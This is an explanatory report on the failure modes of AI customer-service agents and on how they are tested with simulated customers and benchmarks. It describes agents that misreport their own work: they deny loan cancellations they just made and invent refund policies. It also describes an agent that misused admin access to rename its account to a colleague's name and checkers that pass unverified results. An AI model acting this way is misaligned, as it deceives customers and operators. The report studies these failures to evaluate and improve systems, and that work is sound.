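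In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had a duty of care to people who used its chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The airline's defence in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, according to the tribunal's summary, which is quoted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation by its*.

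The ruling settled who was liable but not what caused the chatbot's error. The airline's website contained the correct policy, and the chatbot linked to it. But the chatbot may have used an outdated document, misread a current one, or repeated a sentence that an employee had written. It may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT came out. These causes need different repairs, because replacing the model would not correct an outdated document or a fixed script.

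The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, had a similar problem in April 2025, but its support bot made up a policy instead of misreading one. Customers were being logged out when they switched computers. The bot told one of them by email that this was expected because a subscription covered only one device. Michael Truell, a co-founder, replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that an AI support bot had given the wrong answer. He added that the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts.

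Truell confirmed that the rule was false and that a bot had stated it, but didn't say what was in the bot's context. The bot's search may have found nothing, or it may have found a page on logins from which the model wrongly inferred the rule. Either way, the orchestration layer could have blocked any policy statement that didn't match a passage in the company's documents. That check would work less well for an error like Air Canada's if the false statement came from an outdated document.

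### What the agent remembers

An orchestration layer can also add text from past conversations. In Huyut's bank, adding eighty harmless entries of customer history raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1% of runs, a small increase that is probably not due to chance (*p* = 0.02). The share of runs that ended in an over-refusal without a violation fell from 1.6% to about 0.4%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of correct runs fell only slightly, from 88.8% to 88.5%. A bank that tracked only correct runs would not have noticed that its agent had become more permissive.

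Huyut doesn't establish why this happened and cites earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, accumulated harmless memories made violations more common, while in another, agents behaved more safely after a few harmless tasks.

Memory can also improve an agent's work if it stores the right things. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran each of Shi and colleagues' 97 tasks four times and let the agent write a short rule after every run. If the agent had failed, it was first shown the correct sequence of actions. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with it. A weaker model, Mistral Large, reached 2.6 times its original success rate with corrections, and 1.6 times when it was told only whether it had succeeded.

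These gains are probably larger than a shop should expect, because the agents faced the same tasks again, whereas Dana's next complaint will differ from her last one. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. As a useful precaution, their design didn't let the agent save anything during a conversation, and after a failure without a correction, the agent could record only what to avoid. An agent that can save its own conclusions at any time could record a wrong guess about the refund policy and repeat it to later customers as fact.

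### A reviewer that makes the same mistakes

The reviewer was the most effective single change in Huyut's experiment. It had access to the manual and the conversation, and when it blocked a call, the agent received the reason and could try something else. Runs with violations fell from 60 of 624 (9.6%) to 40 (6.4%). Over-refusals stayed about the same, at 1.6% without the reviewer and 1.4% with it, although Huyut had predicted they would rise. The reviewer blocked at least one action in 14.1% of runs and multiplied the amount of input text by about 1.8.

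Reviewers can also make results worse. Gringras's critic made models worse at questions whose answer was in the passage, and Huyut cites a mathematics experiment by Tanveer (2026) in which a reviewer rejected 35% of correct answers from the same model. The bank's reviewer may have done better because it could compare each action with a written rule.

The reviewer did not help with the 14-day limit on cancelling loans. Agents handled 66.7% of the loan cases correctly both with and without it, and the rate ranged only from 67% to 71% across the layers. The simulated date was always 26 October 2026, and the bank counts from the day after signing, so the agent should cancel a loan signed on 12 October on request, but a loan signed on 11 October is one day too late. Agents cancelled loans they shouldn't have in 154 of the 287 runs that contained a violation. Some of those loans were mortgages,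 but Huyut attributes the failures mainly to date arithmetic.

The layers changed where the model got the policy and whether anything checked its actions, but with every layer the model still had to count the days. The reviewer was the same model, so it probably miscounted in the same way. If the loan record included a field reading "day 15 of 14", neither the agent nor the reviewer would have to count.

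The reviewer helped with one rule that involves dates, which gives customers up to thirteen months to claim a refund for an unauthorised payment. It raised the share of correct runs on those cases from 68.8% to 87.5%, possibly because a limit in months depends less often on a single day. Huyut's conclusion that rules with dates failed with every layer is therefore a little too strong.

### Violations that the agent denies

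In 26% of the runs with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a loan that was past the time limit for cancellation. The customer's scripted second message then asked for an exception, and the agent replied that the period had expired and it could not cancel the loan. The customer would believe the loan was still in place.

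The problem was most common in the pipeline, where it occurred in 41% of violations. There, the model writes its list of actions and its message in a single reply, with the actions first. In several runs, the model mistakenly listed the cancellation and then corrected the date in the message, but the software still executed the cancellation. An operator with this design could have the model write out the dates before the actions, or have software hold any reply whose actions and message disagree.

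The 26% is an estimate based on labels from two language models, and Huyut counted only denials that both models flagged. The labels agreed well with Huyut's own reading of 100 runs. The scripted customer message may have inflated the number, though, because it was worded as if the agent had refused, even when the agent had just cancelled the loan.

The opposite error, false success, was much rarer in Huyut's bank than in Advani's airline and retail runs. A pattern search found it in 0.1% of runs, perhaps because the bank's tools never failed, so the agent rarely had a failed action to report as successful. An operator who samples chats for quality control would record the denials as correct refusals.

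### Five steps at 95%

Suppose that a refund takes five steps: finding the order, finding the policy, working out the amount, requesting the right action and reporting the result. If each step goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the chance that all five go right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so almost one refund in four contains an error. Now add a check after each step that finds and repairs a share *c* of the errors. The chance that a step ends correctly rises to 0.95 + 0.05*c*.

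| Check after each step | All five steps right |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Repairs one error in three | 84% |
| Repairs four errors in five | 95% |
| Repairs four in five, but none in one step | 91% |

The reviewer in Huyut's bank removed roughly one in three violations. In the last row, the reviewer shares the agent's weakness at one step, such as counting days, and that step causes more than half of the remaining failures.

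The check can also block correct steps. If it blocks 2% of them, it interrupts about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵) of refunds in which all five steps were correct.

In the table, whatever finds an error also repairs it. Suppose instead that the shop has one check at the end, which catches four bad results in five and sends them to an employee. The agent still completes 77% of refunds correctly. About 18% go to the employee, and fewer than 5% reach the customer with an error. That is much better for the customer than no check, but the agent is no more capable, and the shop needs staff to handle nearly a fifth of its refunds.

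### How an error enters

Some operators divide these steps among several agents. In a larger lamp shop, one agent might read Dana's message and choose a specialist, a second decide on the refund, and a third write the reply. At each handoff, the next agent usually gets a summary, which can leave out a condition, much as Gringras's map-reduce layer lost the answer options.

Handoffs can also fail because of ordinary software bugs. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) covers 944 problems that developers reported in 21 projects. Problems with orchestration and execution were the most common kind. In one, a managing agent passed on structured data where the software expected plain text.

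Researchers often classify failures in such systems with MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), MAST is based on more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks and has 14 failure types in three categories. The categories cover faults in system design, agents that work at cross purposes, and weak verification.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, applied these types to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions. A run could have several types, and the average was 2.9. These were among the most frequent:

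| MAST failure type | Runs out of 95 | What it could look like in the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 49 | An agent refunds $180 despite the $100 limit. |
| Incorrect verification | 44 | A checking agent approves the refund after looking at the wrong order. |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 44 | No agent checks whether the ticket exists. |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | 43 | An agent concludes that an employee must decide, then requests the refund. |
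| Repeating steps | 33 | An agent looks up the same order over and over. |
| Stopping too early | 22 | An agent closes the case after the lookup. |
| Not asking for clarification | 12 | Dana has two late orders, and an agent guesses which one she means. |

A shop that knew only the type of failure would not know what to fix. Of the 44 runs with incorrect verification, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, 6 with a garbled handoff, 4 with a misread result and 2 with a faulty task description. A better checking agent might catch an invented fact by looking for its source. But if the handoff garbled the task, the checker may be verifying a good answer to the wrong question.

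Wang and colleagues therefore traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. In the runs where they could measure this by step, half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of these errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information, and 26% were invented facts or results. In one system, where a managing agent builds a team for each question, about 20% of failed runs went wrong before the team started because the manager passed on the wrong task.

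### How it travels and surfaces

One trace that Wang and colleagues describe shows all three stages. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software and then install it. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It then treated the question as asked and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. The run ended with nothing installed. An operator who looked only at the end of the trace might conclude that the agent waited too long and add a time limit, which would shorten the wait but wouldn't fix the renamed account or the misdirected question.

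In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run ended. In 41 of those runs, an agent received the contradicting evidence but never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response completely removed the error. A new plan often changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

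These numbers can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures. Most runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and corrected itself would have succeeded, so they wouldn't be in the sample. In addition, a language model annotated the runs. Its choice of the first error was within one step of a human's choice of the decisive error in 59% of the runs that allow a comparison, although the two labels don't mean quite the same thing.

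*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 failed debates, in which several models discuss a question before answering, with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, so successful groups evidently made mistakes too but corrected them. A wrong framing of the question persisted through the discussion in 60% of the failures, compared with 8% of the successes. Increasing a group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The debates were over test questions and used fairly small models, so the percentages don't carry over to a shop, but the results suggest that adding a source of evidence helps more than adding an agent.

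OrchestraBench, by Chen and colleagues, measures how errors travel by planting them. A single Claude model works through a chain of calculations in which each stage uses the result of the one before, and the researchers introduce one of five faults taken from MAST. With 30 runs for each fault, the final answer was correct this often:

| Planted fault | Arithmetic chain | Same chain as a loan approval |
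|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| Unclear instructions | 30% | 40% |
| A wrong value in the context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting results from two agents | 0% | 0% |
| Acting before the information is complete | 0% | 0% |

A failed tool is easy to notice, and the model could do the calculation by hand, but a wrong value looks like any other number. Retrying didn't help with the last three faults, because the model started again from the same bad input. Excluding tool failures, a fault planted in the first stage spoiled an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. Much of that increase follows from the design, since every stage needs the previous result.

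Chen and colleagues then told the model to look for anomalies and correct them. It recovered from 67% of the hidden faults when it also received the correct earlier value, and from 8% when it didn't, which was no better than without the instruction. A reviewer in the lamp shop would likewise need the delivery date from the database, because it can't tell from the first agent's summary alone whether the date is right.

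When agents read one another's messages repeatedly, a false claim can also come back to the agent that started it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like an infection. In each round, an agent that reads the claim from another agent adopts it with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

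β ρ(*A*) > δ

where the matrix *A* records who reads whom and ρ(*A*) is its largest eigenvalue in absolute terms, a measure of how strongly messages feed back. For three agents that all read each other, ρ(*A*) is 2. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a group without a central agent. With those values, the left side is 0.74, about thirty times the right side, and the agents would have to drop false claims in about three rounds out of four to stop the spread. In a one-way chain, ρ(*A*) is zero and the claim can't circulate, but each agent can still pass it to the next.

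A system can fail by sending a task to the wrong agent or tool. Chen and colleagues compared ways of routing 26 tasks to one of four methods, such as calling a tool or splitting the task up. A router that relied on keywords and labels was right in all 16 cases where these matched the task and in none of the 10 where they were missing or misleading. A language model that read the task descriptions got all 26 right. A simple program that compared the words of each description with examples also got the 10 difficult cases right, so the keyword router's errors came from the information it used, not from the lack of a language model. In the lamp shop, a keyword router might send "I don't want a refund, I want my lamp" to the refund agent.

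Sometimes the software around the agents makes the final error. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the agent in charge and stopped the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Earlier annotators had blamed the agent in charge for 4 of the 25 and another agent, usually the one that browsed the web, for the other 21. To avoid that mistake, an operator has to record whether each message came from the model or the software.

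## Testing with simulated customers

Many of the failures described above, such as a duplicate refund or a ticket that the agent never opened, appear only when a complete agent talks to someone and changes records. An operator can look for them before launch by having the agent serve a simulated customer on a copy of its systems. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench. The earlier experiment with two customers of the same name used retail tasks from τ-bench.

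### One test from start to finish

For Dana's refund, a test in the style of τ-bench would run like this:

1. Software loads a database of invented customers, orders and payments. It contains Dana's late order for $180, with no refund and no ticket.
2. The agent gets the shop's policy in its system prompt, along with the descriptions of its tools.
3. The simulated customer gets a private goal. It plays Dana, knows her order number, wants the whole $180 and objects if the agent refuses.
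4. The two models talk. The agent's tool calls change the test database, but the simulated Dana sees only the agent's messages.
5. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the expected one, which contains an open ticket and no refund.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions for success in τ-bench. The final database must be identical to the expected one, and the agent's messages must contain all the information that the task requires. Software checks the messages by searching for fixed pieces of text, so an agent that had to tell a customer the total of her order could fail if it wrote "one hundred and eighty dollars" instead of "180".

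The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too. The agent can't change the settings on the simulated customer's phone, so it has to tell the customer what to do. The latest version also includes the banking tasks of τ-Knowledge.

### Current scores and faulty tasks

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated these tests into Japanese in *J-tau* and found mistakes in the English originals. The table shows the share of English tasks that some recent models solved, averaged over three runs per task, after the researchers corrected a scoring mistake.

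| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.7% | 64.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% |

About 10% of the airline and retail tasks are invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't determine which one to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the card in the reference solution. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.1% of the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair and 27.8% of six that needed repair. After repair and translation, it solved 77.8% of those six. A score of 87% may therefore be close to the best a careful agent can get, and a gap of a few points between two strong models means little.

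τ-bench mistakenly treated a model's empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults. It retried those runs and left them out of the score if the fault persisted. Under that rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, higher than any of the larger models in the comparison, even though it had ended 75 of its 150 runs with an empty reply. When Yano and colleagues counted runs with empty replies or malformed tool calls as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. A shop would make the same mistake in its own tests if it discarded every run that crashed.

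The simulated customer causes some failures, so the pass rate alone can make an agent look worse than it is. In the Japanese retail tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 runs. A judge model attributed 23 of these failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test itself. The simulated customer's share may be lower in English, because it followed its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese.

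### The chance of succeeding every time

An agent can handle Dana's request correctly today and get an identical request wrong tomorrow. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that *k* independent attempts at the same task all succeed. If a tester runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The tester then averages this over all tasks.

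Suppose the agent handles Dana's case correctly in six of eight runs. Its estimated chance of success on one attempt is 6/8, or 75%. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed is 15/70, or about 21%. If four customers brought the same complaint, the shop could expect to serve all four correctly about one time in five.

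Counting combinations avoids a bias in the simpler calculation, 0.75⁴, which gives 32%. That calculation would be right if the agent's true success rate were exactly 75%, but six successes in eight runs is only an estimate of it. Overestimating the rate raises its fourth power by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so the simpler calculation gives too high an answer on average.

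Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In the example, pass@4 would be 100%, because any four of the eight runs include at least two successes. The measure is useful to someone who can try four pieces of code and keep the one that works, but Dana's shop can't do that with refunds.

An average can hide how an agent's failures are spread across tasks, as the banking tasks of τ-Knowledge showed. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which has 555 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and customer support, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved an average of 85.5% of tasks over three rounds and 78.2% in all three. If the tasks were equally hard, it would have solved only about 63% (0.855³) in all three, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks too. GPT-6 Sol was less consistent in *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues,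 2026), a harder test based on the procedures of a payments company. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs but solved only 40.0% of tasks in all three attempts.

### Right records, wrong procedure

Suppose two agents at a bank file the same dispute about a payment that the customer never authorised. The bank also wants the complaint in writing, but only one agent tells the customer this and gives the address to send it to. Regulation E, a US banking rule, requires the bank to give this information when a customer reports the error orally. A test like τ-bench would pass both agents because the two disputes in the database are identical.

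*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this difference, with 120 tasks, 20 each from banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Each run gets separate verdicts on the outcome, based on the final records, and the process, based on the trace.

The process requirements come from 53 rule cards. Each card lists a legal source, the obligation, the evidence that the trace should contain, and how to check for it. The card for Regulation E, for example, applies when a customer complains orally and the bank requires written confirmation. The agent must then tell the customer about the requirement and where to send the written confirmation before asking them to confirm the dispute. The researchers chose that cutoff, which is not in the regulation, because a grader can find it in a trace.

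Ordinary code checks the order of events, the use of tools, and whether the submitted details match the ones the customer confirmed. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks language requirements, such as not promising a result the agent can't guarantee. A run passes on process only if it passes both sets of checks.

Seven models attempted every task once, which produced 840 runs. The agent reached the right outcome in 582 of them (69.3%), but it also followed the required process in only 116 (13.8%). The results varied widely between fields:

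| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecoms | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |
| All | 69.3% | 13.8% |

In one insurance run, GPT-5.4-mini submitted a correct request to review a written-off vehicle after the customer had confirmed every detail, but it never checked whether the customer had the authority to report the claim. Skipping that check would matter a great deal with a customer who lacked the authority.

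Scoring the process as well as the outcome can also separate models that otherwise tie. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 did so while following the process in 21.7% of runs, compared with 13.3% for DeepSeek. With 120 runs per model, such differences are uncertain. Only six of the 21 comparisons between models were statistically significant.

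### A draft that the customer confirms

In these runs, the agent could not submit anything itself. It prepared a draft, such as a dispute with a transaction number, an amount and a reason, and asked the customer to confirm it. Software then submitted the draft if its details matched what the customer had confirmed. In the lamp shop, this would stop the agent from cancelling an order other than the one Omar had agreed to cancel. But the simulated customer checks only the details, so it can't detect whether the agent left out a notice that the law requires.

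Yu and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 submit requests directly. The share of runs with the right outcome and process fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, mostly because some of the checks penalised direct submission itself. Without those checks, the rate was 18.3%. The remaining difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from 10 points worse to 5 points better), so the comparison is weak evidence for the draft.

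The comparison method is also unclear. Both modes reportedly used the same recorded conversations, but 64.2% of outcomes were right in one and 67.5% in the other. The case for a draft therefore rests on what the software prevents, such as submission without confirmation, rather than on this measurement.

### How strict grading produces 13.8%

A single missed requirement fails the whole run in CXBench, whether the judge rates it critical, major or minor. Occasional failures therefore add up, as with the shop's 20 rules. An agent that met each of ten requirements 85% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all ten in about 20% of runs. Of the 582 runs with the right outcome, 116 (also about 20%) passed on process. The researchers don't report how many runs failed only on minor points, so we can't treat 13.8% as the share of conversations that were safe for customers.

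The score also depends heavily on the judge model. Of the 466 runs that reached the right outcome but failed on process, 329 failed only because of the judge's findings. The judge does not seem to have been too harsh by its own checklist. A human expert reviewed 120 conversations and agreed with the judge on 106, passing 27 of the 120 while the judge passed 33. However, the researchers had used these conversations to improve the judge, and the expert was a software engineer, so the agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are legally correct. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 of the runs raised the combined pass rate only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

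One insurance rule comes from a company's own workflow rather than from law. It requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking the caller's authority. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 466 runs. Without it, one model would have passed 24 tasks instead of 18.

The gap is much smaller in BizAgentBench, which uses only code to check the process and concentrates on conditions with serious consequences. In one example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays a $60 bill breaks the rule, even though later refunds bring the balance back above the limit. Qwen3.8-27B reached its goal in 42.0% of runs and did so validly in 32.7%, a gap of 9.3 points, compared with 55.5 points in CXBench. The two tests use different tasks and models, but much of the contrast probably comes from what each one counts as a process failure.

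A lamp shop could use both kinds of grading if it reported them separately. A refund to someone who never proved their identity should block a launch, while a missing sentence about delivery times might only need a change to the prompt.

### How simulated customers differ from people

All these results depend on a language model that plays the customer. To test how much the choice of that model matters, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A shop that updated its simulated customer between two tests could mistake this kind of difference for an improvement in its agent.

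They then had people play the customer. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each received written instructions for four tasks and chatted with the same GPT-4o agent. The researchers had picked 18 tasks by difficulty, three for each possible result in five runs with a simulated customer, from no successes to five. They measured the gap between people and simulated customers as

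gap = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

where *h*ᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *s*ᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks, compared with an average of 50%, set by design, with simulated customers. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. When tasks were grouped by the agent's success rate with simulated customers, the gap between simulated customers and people averaged 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

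Part of this pattern would have appeared even with perfect simulated customers. If the agent solves a task one time in five on average, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row. Some tasks therefore landed in the hardest group through bad luck, and the agent would have done better on them in a new set of runs. This effect can't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because 39.0% is well below the 50% average.

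The simulated customers also used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. Most of the other failures with people happened because participants misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. Some of these mistakes come from the experiment, since real customers aren't given instructions. But real customers do forget details and explain only part of what they want, and a good agent has to handle that.

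Simulated customers represented some people less accurately than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the results with real people by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The difference between the two groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were not significant. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would have missed that its agent served some customers much worse.

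The experiment covered one old agent and one kind of shop. Newer agents may cope better with unclear requests, and newer models may play customers better, but neither follows from higher scores on τ-bench.

### Customers who cooperate too much

A simulated customer usually answers the agent's questions, accepts reasonable explanations and stays on the subject. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, call this tendency benevolence bias. It can hide failures that occur only after an unusual reply, and more runs with the same cooperative customer may never produce one.

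Their remedy is to restart tests from the middle of a conversation. Software saves the complete state of the test before each customer message. A language model then picks the customer message that would change the conversation most if it were different, and writes three alternatives that keep the customer's goal. The software chooses the one least similar to the original and continues from the saved state. Suppose the lamp shop's agent offers Omar store credit and he answers, "No, I want the money." An alternative might be "Does it expire?", which could lead the agent to invent an expiry date.

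With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, six complete runs of every τ-bench airline task exposed failures in 40 tasks and used 1.1 million tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Two complete runs and four continuations exposed failures in 43 tasks and used 1.0 million tokens. The gain is modest, and these results don't measure how often real customers would encounter a failure, because the method is designed to find unusual replies. A judge model also rated the customer's intended goal as missing from about 28% of the original messages and 25% of the alternatives. Before a shop repairs its agent, it should check that the simulated customer's messages still matched the intended goal.

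An operator can also instruct the simulated customer to be curt or insistent, or to give wrong information at first. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite narrowed the gap between them and real people for some of the groups where it was largest.

### Simulated and live conversations at Nubank

A shop mainly needs to know whether the version of its agent that does better in simulation will also do better with customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) examines four versions of the Card Delivery agent at Nubank, a digital bank in Brazil, all of which had already served customers. For each version, the researchers compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 from Snowglobe, a commercial simulator. They also built a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer with similar background information but no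 detailed plan for each conversation. A judge model scored every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card. The table gives the average failure rate.

| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions, and its ranking differed from the ranking by real scores only in swapping versions 1 and 3. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real scores, compared with −0.09 for the simpler simulator, which ranked the best version last.

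Four versions are too few to allow a firm conclusion, because a random ranking would have at most one neighbouring pair in the wrong order one time in six. Both simulators' results also differed from the real failure rates by an average of 5.7 points. The simpler simulator was closer for the first three versions but missed the improvement in the fourth. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

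The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three. Nubank's experts correctly identified 77 of 100 conversations as real or simulated. An agent that handles long explanations well may still struggle with customers who write only a word or two.

Nubank then used simulation to develop a successor, Card Management, which handles more kinds of request. The team tried five versions and kept the one with the lowest rate of unnecessary transfers to employees, 16.0% in simulation compared with 22.4% for the first version. In a live test against the old agent, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points. The net promoter score, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of critics, rose by 36.7 points.

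These are large gains for customers, but they don't measure what simulation contributed. The new agent could do more than the old one, and Nubank had no comparison agent that the same team had built without simulation. The claim that simulation made development 4.8 times faster has the same weakness, because it compares the time per version for two different agents.

The second live test is more informative because it changed only the Card Management agent's model and adjusted its prompt. Alcobaça and colleagues first tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They picked Qwen3.5-122B, although it failed to retrieve the necessary status information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. They revised the prompt until this failure became less common before testing the agent with customers. The share of customers who finished without asking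 for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and the recommendation score did not change significantly.

Neither live measure shows whether the agent did what it claimed. A customer who wrongly believes that a new card is on its way may leave without asking for a human and give a good rating. The simulations couldn't check the agent's claims against final records either, because Snowglobe has no database. When the agent calls a tool that reads or changes customer records, a language model makes up a plausible result. This protects real accounts and makes tests easy to set up, but the tests miss faults in the bank's software. Meta could have run thousands of such conversations without finding the code that sent reset links to the wrong address, because the simulation would have made up results instead of running that code.

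### What a phone call adds

A phone agent can fail before its language model receives any text. Many voice agents chain three models: one that turns speech into text, a language model that decides what to do, and one that turns the answer into speech. If the first model transcribes order 4471 as 4417, the language model receives the number of another customer's order. Other agents use a single model that takes in and produces sound. Both kinds of agent have to detect when the caller has finished speaking, and one that answers too early may act on half a request.

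*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents in 3,300 simulated calls. Each agent played a bank employee who could freeze, cancel, replace or activate cards, and worked with a real database that the software reset before every call. The simulated callers had private goals, accents and speaking styles, and about a third pressed the agent to break a rule. A judge model compared what the agent said with its tool calls and their results.

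The agents completed between 43.0% and 71.0% of the calls correctly. Connection problems explain few of the failures, since 98.3% of calls connected. The scores can't be compared with those in CXBench, because most calls had to meet only one stated condition. They also don't show how much harder speech is than text, because the agents used different language models. Those built from separate parts mostly used GPT-4.1-mini, an old, small model. The researchers work for Veris AI, which sells the simulation platform.

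The agents were good at refusing callers who failed the identity check, but they often told the caller which answer was wrong. Someone who has a stolen card and knows the owner's name could use these replies to keep guessing the address until the agent accepted it. Meyer and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for refusing the request and for protecting the information.

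## Testing each configuration and watching it in live use

The lamp shop can use a simulated customer to find out that its agent requests improper refunds, but not to find out which part of the agent to repair. To find that part, the shop can run the same cases on several configurations that each differ in one part. It can later use the same method to check whether a change has made the agent worse.

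### Adding and removing parts

Suppose the shop has 100 test cases like Dana's, in which a customer asks for more than $100 after a late delivery. The agent should open a ticket, but in 19 cases it requests a forbidden refund. Its order lookup returns the free-text notes field, and its orchestration layer adds summaries of the customer's earlier chats. The shop starts with the bare model and adds one part at a time:

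| Configuration | Forbidden requests in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Bare model, with the refund rule and order details in one message | 2 |
| With the complete system prompt | 2 |
| With the tools, but without the notes field | 3 |
| With the notes field | 4 |
| With summaries of earlier chats (the complete agent) | 19 |

In the first two rows, the model has no tools, so the shop asks it to write out the tool call it would make. Otherwise the shop would be comparing an opinion about a refund in those rows with a request to pay one in the others.

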